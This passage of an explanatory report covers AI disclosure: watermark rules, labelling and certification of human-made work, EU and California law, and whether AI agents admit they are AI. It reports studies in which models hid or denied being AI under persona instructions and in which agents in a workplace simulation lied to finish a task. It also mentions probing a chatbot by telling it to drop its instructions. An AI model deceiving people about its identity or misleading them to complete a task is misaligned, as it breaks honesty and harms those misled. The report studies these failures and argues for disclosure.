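The European rule should also stop customers within the EU from leaving one provider for a rival that doesn't watermark, at least among providers that obey it. Outside the EU, providers that watermark remain at a disadvantage. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, while OpenAI said that watermarking would not be "a global default at launch" and limited it in ChatGPT to eligible EU users. OpenAI says that a regional launch gives it room to learn from real use. The regional launch also avoids a competitive risk in every country where the law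 doesn't require a watermark.

OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models turn on watermarks anywhere in the world. If OpenAI published the share that do so without a legal duty, it would be a good measure of demand for voluntary marking. Some of these businesses may count as providers in the EU, because they put a model into a product under their own name.

A mandate is easier to enforce on providers than on users, because there are few large providers, a regulator can test their products, and a built-in watermark doesn't rely on each user's honesty. But it is hard to enforce against someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer. If public detectors made watermarked text risky to use, the people with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to switch to such models, and the watermark would mostly identify people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

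### Labels only where people could be misled

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade body that cites the 31.5% fall in clicks to argue against blanket labelling, wants labels only where AI could mislead consumers. Its policy would require a label on an advertisement that shows a real person saying something they never said, but not on one with an AI-retouched background. This resembles American law, under which an advertisement is deceptive if it would give a reasonable consumer a false impression about something that matters to them. A separate federal rule bans reviews attributed to people who don't exist, including AI-generated reviews, with penalties of up to roughly $50,000 per violation.

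This approach spares harmless uses such as colour correction from the penalty and keeps labels rare enough for people to notice. If AI banners attract more clicks than human-made ones until they are labelled, the label may also mislead viewers by suggesting that the product is worse.

It is hard to decide what counts as misleading. If a third of viewers lose interest when they learn that AI made an advertisement, its origin apparently matters to them, so the IAB's own evidence can support the case for disclosure. The answer depends on whether a dislike of AI-made work deserves the same protection as a preference about a product's price or ingredients. Someone who buys a handmade card for the care behind it has a stronger claim to know than someone who buys shampoo after seeing an AI-generated picture of the bottle.

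Selective labelling also leaves the decision to the advertiser, which has the most to lose from disclosure. The advertiser has to judge whether its own advertisement could mislead, and the cases where disclosure matters most to consumers are often those where it would reduce sales the most. The rule could still work if a regulator reviewed these decisions after publication and fined advertisers for bad ones, but without such checks it is close to voluntary labelling.

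### Statistics instead of labels

A publisher could also report how much AI it uses overall without saying where. Suppose 20 of its 100 books contain AI text, and labelling those 20 would cut their sales by 6%. If the publisher announced only the total, readers might treat every book as having a one-in-five chance of containing AI text, and each book's sales would fall by 1.2%. The publisher's total loss is the same if the books sell equally well, but each AI-assisted author loses 1.2% of sales instead of 6%.

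Authors would then have little reason to hide AI use from the publisher, since one more admission would lower everyone's sales by only 0.06%. But readers would still not know which books to avoid, and authors who use no AI would lose 1.2% of their sales because of other authors' choices, so they would want a way to set their own books apart.

Statistics are better suited to measuring AI use than to informing buyers, and an imperfect watermark detector is good enough for this purpose. If a detector's error rates are known, the share of marked texts in a large collection is:

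share marked = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of marked texts caught − false-positive rate)

For the longer passages, Nemecek and colleagues found that the detector caught 59% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. At those rates, if the detector flagged 12.6% of the texts in a collection, about 20% would be marked, since (0.126 − 0.01) / (0.59 − 0.01) = 0.20. Researchers can make this estimate without accusing any individual author, so authors gain nothing by evading detection. The estimate would cover only text from providers whose detectors the researchers could use, and the error rates would have to fit the kind and length of text in the collection.

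### Certifying human-made work

Certification shifts the burden of disclosure to people who don't use AI. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has offered a "Human Authored" mark since 2025. Authors register a book and attest that a person wrote its text, though the Guild allows minor uses of AI such as spellchecking. Authors have a reason to take part because they can expect a benefit from the mark instead of a penalty.

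If certification raises sales, people who used AI still have an incentive to claim the mark falsely, and the scheme relies on their word. If a false claim has a 5% chance of exposure, it is profitable on average unless exposure costs at least 19 times what the mark earns (0.95 / 0.05). People with little reputation to lose would again be the most tempted.

Watermark detectors can catch some false claims that a work was made without AI, but they can't confirm true ones. Anthropic warns that text without a detectable mark may still come from Claude. Photographs can carry better proof, because some cameras attach signed metadata that records where an image came from. These cameras use C2PA, the same open standard that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI images. People can strip this metadata from a file but can't easily forge it. A photographer who keeps the original file can therefore prove that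 the image came from a camera, while a novelist has no similar way to prove that a book was written without AI.

A certificate from a trusted third party might also avoid the suspicion that workers in Niszczota and Grützner's experiment faced when they denied using AI. If there were enough reliable certificates, buyers would begin to wonder why a photograph had none, and this could start the unravelling that AI labels can't. Photographers with older cameras would then lose sales alongside people who used AI.

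## Whether AI agents should say what they are when it costs them success

A watermark can only show where a finished text or image came from. In a live conversation, a person can ask whether they are talking to an AI, but they don't always get a true answer.

### What models say when people ask

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six text models. It also tested two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, by voice. The researchers asked 20 versions of the same question, such as "Are you a human?" and "Are you a chatbot?", under 35 sets of instructions. Only a clear statement that the system was an AI counted as disclosure, so both evasive answers and claims to be human failed.

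When instructed to be helpful assistants, most of the text models disclosed that they were AI almost every time they were asked, though EVI disclosed it much less often. When the instructions gave the model a human name, sex and age, disclosure fell below 50% for most of the text models. The models may have treated the question as role-play, but a customer can't see the operator's instructions. If a company names its chatbot Jane and describes her as a friendly 20-year-old, a caller who asks whether Jane is human presumably wants a serious answer.

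*RealityTest* (2026), a second test from the same institute, used questions from ordinary people. The researchers first asked 503 British adults whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a human or an AI, and 62.6% said they had, mostly with customer service. They then showed 784 people in 49 countries the last turn of an imagined conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was a human or an AI.

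| What people said next | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 30.9% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Asked about the other side's life or role | 18.0% | "Are you married?" |
| Asked for something an AI might not manage | 10.7% | "Can we video call?" |
| Tried a known weakness of AI systems | 3.2% | Telling it to drop its instructions and give a recipe |
| Did not probe | 37.3% | Leaving, or checking the story elsewhere |

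Some people in the last group had misunderstood the task, so the true share who wouldn't probe is uncertain.

The researchers used only the direct questions to test 17 text models and six speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The instructions described the role but did not mention disclosure. The text models disclosed between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and OpenAI's models ranged from 13% for GPT-4o to 86% for GPT-5.1. Newer models have since replaced all of these at the top of the market and could disclose at quite different rates.

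The wording of the question explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did (26% versus 18% for text, and 37% versus 10% for speech). Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed less than half the time for some wordings. A company that tests its agent with one or two standard questions could therefore badly overestimate how honest it will be with customers.

The two tests gave opposite results for voice. In the first, GPT-4o disclosed more often by voice than by text. In *RealityTest*, the four models tested in both formats disclosed one to ten percentage points less often by voice. This may be because people asked different questions aloud than in writing.

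Models also disclosed less in scenarios based on scams, dating and social media deception than in customer service. People were least likely to ask directly whether they were talking to an AI in those same scenarios. On a dating site, asking a real match whether they are a bot could end the conversation. People therefore seem least likely to get a clear answer where a mistake would hurt them most. In both tests, an operator could suppress most disclosure by instructing the model to hide that it was an AI.

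### Agents that mislead to finish a task

Honesty can make it harder for an AI agent to complete its task, whereas a model loses nothing by answering a test question honestly. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) sets up this conflict in a simulated workplace, where four employees each left a personal AI agent to divide up their team's work. Private messages showed that two of the employees, Alice and Carol, refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because of past harassment, but one of them had to. The agent running the discussion kept asking for reasons, and the agents had instructions not to reveal anything private. An agent could lie, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or give in.

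Of the 140 agents that represented Alice or Carol and ran on openly available models, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those, 107 misled the others, although nobody had told them to. Forty-one made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task, and 66 gave a reason that was true but wasn't their actual motive. Even so, only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid division of work, because both agents usually insisted on the same task.

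These agents were hiding a user's secret, not the fact that they were AI, and many people would forgive a lie that protects someone from harassment. Still, the results are relevant to identity disclosure. As the confidentiality instructions became stronger, the share of agents that revealed the secret fell from 71% to 1%, but the share that misled nobody also fell, from 38% to about 20%. An operator who tells an agent to keep confidential that it is an AI may therefore lead it to lie without asking it to. About 30% of agents made false claims whether or not they were also instructed never to lie.

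Instructing a model to be honest is therefore a weak guarantee that it will be. Gausen and colleagues recommend building disclosure into the model, for example by rewarding honest answers about identity during training or adding a filter that recognises the question and blocks an evasive reply. An announcement at the start of a call is easier to guarantee, because the operator can play a recording before the model speaks.

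### Four possible rules

The weakest rule is that an agent must never deny being an AI. An agent following this rule can still dodge when asked whether it is one, as one model did by calling the question "kinda deep".

A stricter rule requires an agent to say it is an AI when asked. Gausen and colleagues propose this as a minimum for every use of AI, because it lets people enjoy a role-play and still check what they are talking to. Their version covers direct questions such as "Are you human?" but not questions about a role ("Are you my girlfriend?") or questions that assume a human life ("How many cats do you have?"). However, nearly a fifth of the responses in *RealityTest* used personal questions to find out whether the other party was an AI. An agent that answered "two cats" would obey the rule and strengthen the person's mistaken belief that it is human.

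Announcing at the start that an agent is an AI also protects people who never think to ask. The most demanding rule requires an agent to announce both its identity and its purpose, for example that it is an AI and that a bank has instructed it to talk customers out of closing their accounts. In the British chatbot experiment, disclosing the purpose halved persuasion, while disclosing identity alone had no measurable effect.

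### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design any AI system meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Under Article 50(5), they must learn this no later than the first interaction. The duty doesn't apply to some law enforcement systems, or when the AI's nature is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

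The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on this duty also require an agent to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must name the person it acts for. One clear notice is usually enough, but the guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice and AI companions. Calling the system an "assistant" is too vague. The freight platform's "intelligent customer service" might fail for the same reason.

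Under the guidelines, the exception for "obvious" cases applies only when almost no doubt remains. It could cover a coding tool available only to professional developers, but probably not an AI that calls the public with a realistic voice.

Some of these requirements go beyond the text of the law. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, by lawyers at the firm Stibbe, points out that Article 50(1) covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the guidelines cover any agent capable of doing so. A court might take a narrower view. The duty falls on the system's provider, not on a business that only uses it, although a business that modifies a system and offers it under its own name becomes a provider. National authorities will handle most enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so the risk when an agent doesn't disclose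 that it is AI may differ between countries.

California's law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity only if the bot's user also intends to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to influence a sale or a vote. A bot that describes a product accurately without disclosing that it is a bot may therefore be legal, and someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers only online communication, so an ordinary telephone call may fall outside it. A bill to amend the law, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

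| Rule | Article 50(1) and its guidelines | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|
| Never deny being an AI | Required | Only where the denial is part of a deception to win a sale or a vote |
| Admit it when asked | Required by the guidelines | No general duty |
| Announce it at the start | Required unless obvious | No general duty, but disclosure prevents liability |
| Announce identity and purpose | Not required, though agents must say whom they act for | Not required |

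### When silence pays

An operator that cares only about its own results faces the same choice as a creator deciding whether to label AI work. Let *S* be the agent's success when nobody knows it is an AI, *d* the share of that success lost by disclosing, *q* the chance of exposure, and *L* the share of success lost if exposure happens:

success with disclosure = S × (1 − d)

average success with silence = S × (1 − q × L)

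An operator benefits from staying silent when the chance of exposure (*q*) multiplied by the resulting loss (*L*) is less than the cut in success from disclosure (*d*). If disclosure cuts success by 11%, *q* × *L* must be below 0.11. For the 79.7% cut in the loan calls, it must be below 0.797. *L* can be greater than 1, because after exposure the operator may also lose other business or be fined.

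| Loss if exposed, as a multiple of the success at stake | Silence pays below this chance of exposure if disclosure costs 11% | If disclosure costs 79.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | Always pays |
| 1 | 11% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 0.55% | 4.0% |

For the lender, disclosure would be worthwhile only if exposure cost far more than the sale itself. The freight platform had much less to gain from silence. If it counts only the drivers who wanted the load, *d* is close to zero, and almost any risk of exposure makes disclosure the better choice.

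The people an agent talks to are unlikely to expose it. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in three-person text chats and afterwards asked 786 participants which teammates were AI. Participants identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI but also called 27.6% of the humans AI, a difference too small to distinguish from guessing. People who knew more about AI did no better.

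On those figures, an undisclosed agent is suspected only about four percentage points more often than a human. Even if the agent lost everything when suspected, *q* × *L* would be about 0.04, so it would still do better by staying silent at either level of disclosure penalty. Detection by software is a greater threat to an operator, because Yan and colleagues could distinguish the AI from the humans very accurately by analysing the same conversations. A regulator or journalist with transcripts might therefore identify an agent that the participants missed.

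Requiring an AI agent to admit what it is when asked would cost an operator less than requiring an opening announcement, because most people wouldn't ask. If 31% of customers asked directly, and disclosure cut sales to them by 79.7%, total sales would fall by about 25%. If disclosure cut sales to them by 11%, total sales would fall by about 3%. The share who ask on a real call is probably much lower, since the people in *RealityTest* had instructions to find out. But customers who ask may dislike AI more than the average customer, which would increase the loss.

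### Costs that fall on other people

The calculation counts only the operator's gains and losses. It leaves out the harm to the person deceived and to honest callers, who lose when people become more suspicious of everyone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender makes 400 extra loans by not disclosing that its caller is an AI. It earns a profit of $100 on each loan, and its average loss from exposure is $5,000 in total, so it gains $35,000. Of the extra borrowers, 300 are better off by $50 each, while 100 regret the loan and are worse off by $300 each. Some people later learn that the caller was an AI and stop answering calls from their bank or clinic, which costs them and those institutions a combined $25,000.

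| Effect of silence | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Lender's profit after exposure costs | +$35,000 |
| Borrowers who benefit | +$15,000 |
| Borrowers who regret the loan | −$30,000 |
| Lost trust in other callers | −$25,000 |
| Total | −$5,000 |

Silence is profitable for the lender but leaves everyone together slightly worse off. If only 50 borrowers regretted their loans, the total would be a gain of $12,500. Someone who judges the practice purely by its consequences would therefore need to know how the borrowers fared, which none of the experiments on sales calls measured. Even a gain wouldn't settle the matter for someone who thinks deceiving those 50 borrowers was wrong in itself.

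### The case for disclosure

People decide whether to stay on a call, what to reveal and what to agree to partly based on who they think is speaking. If an agent lets them believe it is human, they make those decisions on a false assumption. This differs from a human salesperson keeping quiet about something else that might put customers off, such as a commission, because most customers expect a salesperson to earn something from a sale, while many assume that a human-sounding caller is human.

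The disclosure penalty is evidence that customers care whether they are dealing with an AI. In the loan calls, about four in five of the chatbot's sales depended on customers not knowing what it was. The consent argument for disclosure is therefore strongest where disclosure loses the operator the most sales, which is also where the operator has the strongest reason to stay silent.

The European Commission also argues that people need to know they are dealing with an AI to decide how much to trust it. The persuasion experiments give this argument only limited support, because the AI label alone did little to protect listeners. Disclosure still matters for other decisions. Someone who knows that a sympathetic voice is software may choose not to mention a medical problem, or may ask who will honour a promise it makes. Naming the person or company responsible for the agent helps with the second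 concern.

Protection from fraud is a common justification for disclosure rules, but criminals will ignore them. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure on request can't help victims who never suspect an AI, such as parents who hear a clone of their child's voice demanding a ransom. Disclosure by honest callers could even make matters worse if people came to assume that any caller who doesn't mention AI is human. Labels on some Instagram images had a similar effect, making unlabelled ones more believable. Disclosure built into the model should still help a little, because criminals would have to bypass it or use another model. A clear rule also makes prosecution easier, since the authorities would only have to prove that the caller hid the AI, not that every claim it made was false.

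Trust between strangers is also a shared resource. Each company that uses a hidden agent keeps all the extra sales, but the suspicion it creates affects every caller, including humans. Gausen and colleagues warn that people could end up permanently on guard, which takes effort and makes ordinary conversation harder. Some of this suspicion would arise anyway, because people know that convincing AI voices exist. Too many AI sales calls, even honest ones, could also stop people answering the phone. But if nearly all AI callers announced themselves, a human caller would at least be more likely to be believed.

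### The case for exceptions

Sometimes people are better off not knowing they are dealing with an AI. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, disclosure reduced cooperation, so the human players and the bot both did worse. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and efficiency, and propose that society decide how much efficiency to give up for transparency.

Exempting agents from disclosure based on how much it reduces their success would give perverse results. Suppose a regulator required disclosure only when it cut success by less than 20%. The freight platform would have to disclose, while the lender could stay silent because many of its customers object to talking to a chatbot. Counting only what the listener loses from disclosure would be better. An undisclosed AI partner in a cooperation game might then qualify for an exception, but an undisclosed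 AI salesperson would not unless its operator could show that the extra customers were better off. The regulator would also need to repeat the measurement, since the penalty may shrink as people get used to AI.

People could instead agree in advance not to be told when they are dealing with an AI. Players of an online game, for example, might accept that some of their partners will be AI and that nobody will say which. Some evidence suggests this need not hurt them. In the experiment that let people hand their decisions in economic games to an AI, players did no worse when they didn't know whether they faced a human or an AI. However, Article 50(1) has no exception for advance consent.

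Another argument for exceptions is that the penalty may be mere prejudice. Employees performed worse when they believed an AI had written their feedback, even though the feedback was the same. Nobody expects a call centre to announce its workers' ethnicity, although some customers would hang up if it did. But that silence protects workers from unfair treatment, whereas when a customer hangs up on a chatbot, the main harm is that its operator loses a sale. Some objections to AI are also reasonable, since a customer may want someone who can depart from a script or take personal responsibility for a promise.

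The comparison with prejudice is more convincing when a person relies on AI to communicate, such as someone who uses it to write fluently in a second language. European law already treats this case differently, because under the guidelines the duty to announce an AI does not apply when a person properly reviews the AI's words and sends them as their own. This exemption would not cover an employee who pastes in a chatbot's answers without reading them.

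Critics can also argue that notices do little good because people stop noticing them. Gausen and colleagues show examples from Claude and Character.AI in which the disclaimer is in small print, and the European Commission warns about "banner blindness". This is a reason to use fewer and clearer notices, but it can't justify sparing operators a heavy loss, because a notice that everyone ignored would lose them no business. A spoken sentence at the start of a call is hard to miss, as the loan calls showed, and an honest answer to a direct question comes when the person is paying attention.

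Companions and role-play are the hardest case for a single rule. Users usually know that the character is an AI and may not want constant reminders. Gausen and colleagues would leave it to the user to ask. The European Commission calls for periodic reminders because some users become emotionally dependent. Lexgo notes that Article 50(1) has no exception for artistic work. Reminders may annoy many users to protect a few, but someone who has begun to forget that a companion is artificial is unlikely to ask.

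None of these arguments justifies a false answer to a sincere question. Someone who asks has shown that the answer matters to them, and lying to them is worse than not volunteering the information. An agent should therefore always admit that it is an AI when sincerely asked, including in role-play when the user steps out of the story. It should say so at the start, even if this makes it less successful, when the person may hand over money, share private information or make a promise. When an agent's job is to change someone's mind, the evidence favours disclosing that purpose too.

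### Lowering the cost without deceiving anyone

An operator can let people choose between an AI and a human. Most job applicants given this choice picked the AI, so offering it need not drive people away. A transfer to a recruiter might also have saved some of the interviews that ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine.

Offering a choice between an AI and a person costs money, because the operator must employ enough staff to make the human option real. If the AI answers at once and a person is available only after two days, many people will choose the AI even if they would rather talk to a person. Operators also have a reason to keep the human option slow, since this saves on wages and makes more customers appear to consent to AI. Any claim that customers prefer the AI should therefore include the waiting times for both options.

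Evidence that the agent is good at its job might also reduce the penalty, but just telling people it is good did not work well in the "AI nurse" experiment. Seeing an algorithm's record can even backfire, as it did in the forecasting experiments.

A guarantee may work better than a claim. A company could promise that a person will review the agent's decisions, or let customers cancel anything they agreed to with it. The recruitment agent's promise of a human decision may be partly why so few applicants left, but the experiment didn't vary that promise, so its effect is unknown. A company could test it by giving half its callers the guarantee straight after the disclosure.

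The best evidence is for human-like speech after disclosure, which won back about as many responses as the freight platform lost by disclosing.

This method has its own risks. Gausen and colleagues cite research in which people respond socially to artificial voices even when they know the voices are artificial. A warm, hesitant voice can therefore raise trust beyond what the agent deserves, as the cloned voices did in the trust game, and may make people forget the disclosure during a long call. Human-like speech is easier to defend when it makes a conversation clearer and more comfortable than when it makes a bad offer more attractive. Briefly reminding customers that they are talking to an AI before they agree to anything would reduce the risk.

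A rival can use most of these methods without disclosing its AI use, so honest operators will still be at a disadvantage unless regulators catch some of those that don't disclose.

### Why late disclosure is a weaker answer

An operator might let the agent finish its pitch before revealing that it is an AI. This delay reduced the loss of sales in the loan calls, and the customer would eventually learn the truth.

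A customer who learns after deciding that they were dealing with an AI can act on it only by cancelling, if they have that right. Disclosure just before the decision is better, but by then the customer has given up time and perhaps private information. They may also carry on out of politeness or because they don't want to waste the call. If these pressures are why late disclosure leads to more sales than early disclosure, the extra sales depend on having deceived the customer earlier.

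A customer who learns only at the end that the voice was artificial may also wonder what else the company has hidden, and may react worse than someone who knew from the start. The loan experiment could have missed this reaction because it measured immediate sales, not whether customers came back. In Europe, late disclosure would also break the rule that people must know they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction.

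Research is one setting where late disclosure is easier to justify. An experiment on whether people can recognise an AI voice would not work if participants were told at the start that it was AI, and the European Commission confirms that systems used solely for scientific research are exempt. Researchers still have to meet ethical standards, and they can explain the deception to participants afterwards. A company that wants more sales has no comparable reason to wait, since it can tell the customer that an AI is calling and then make the same offer.
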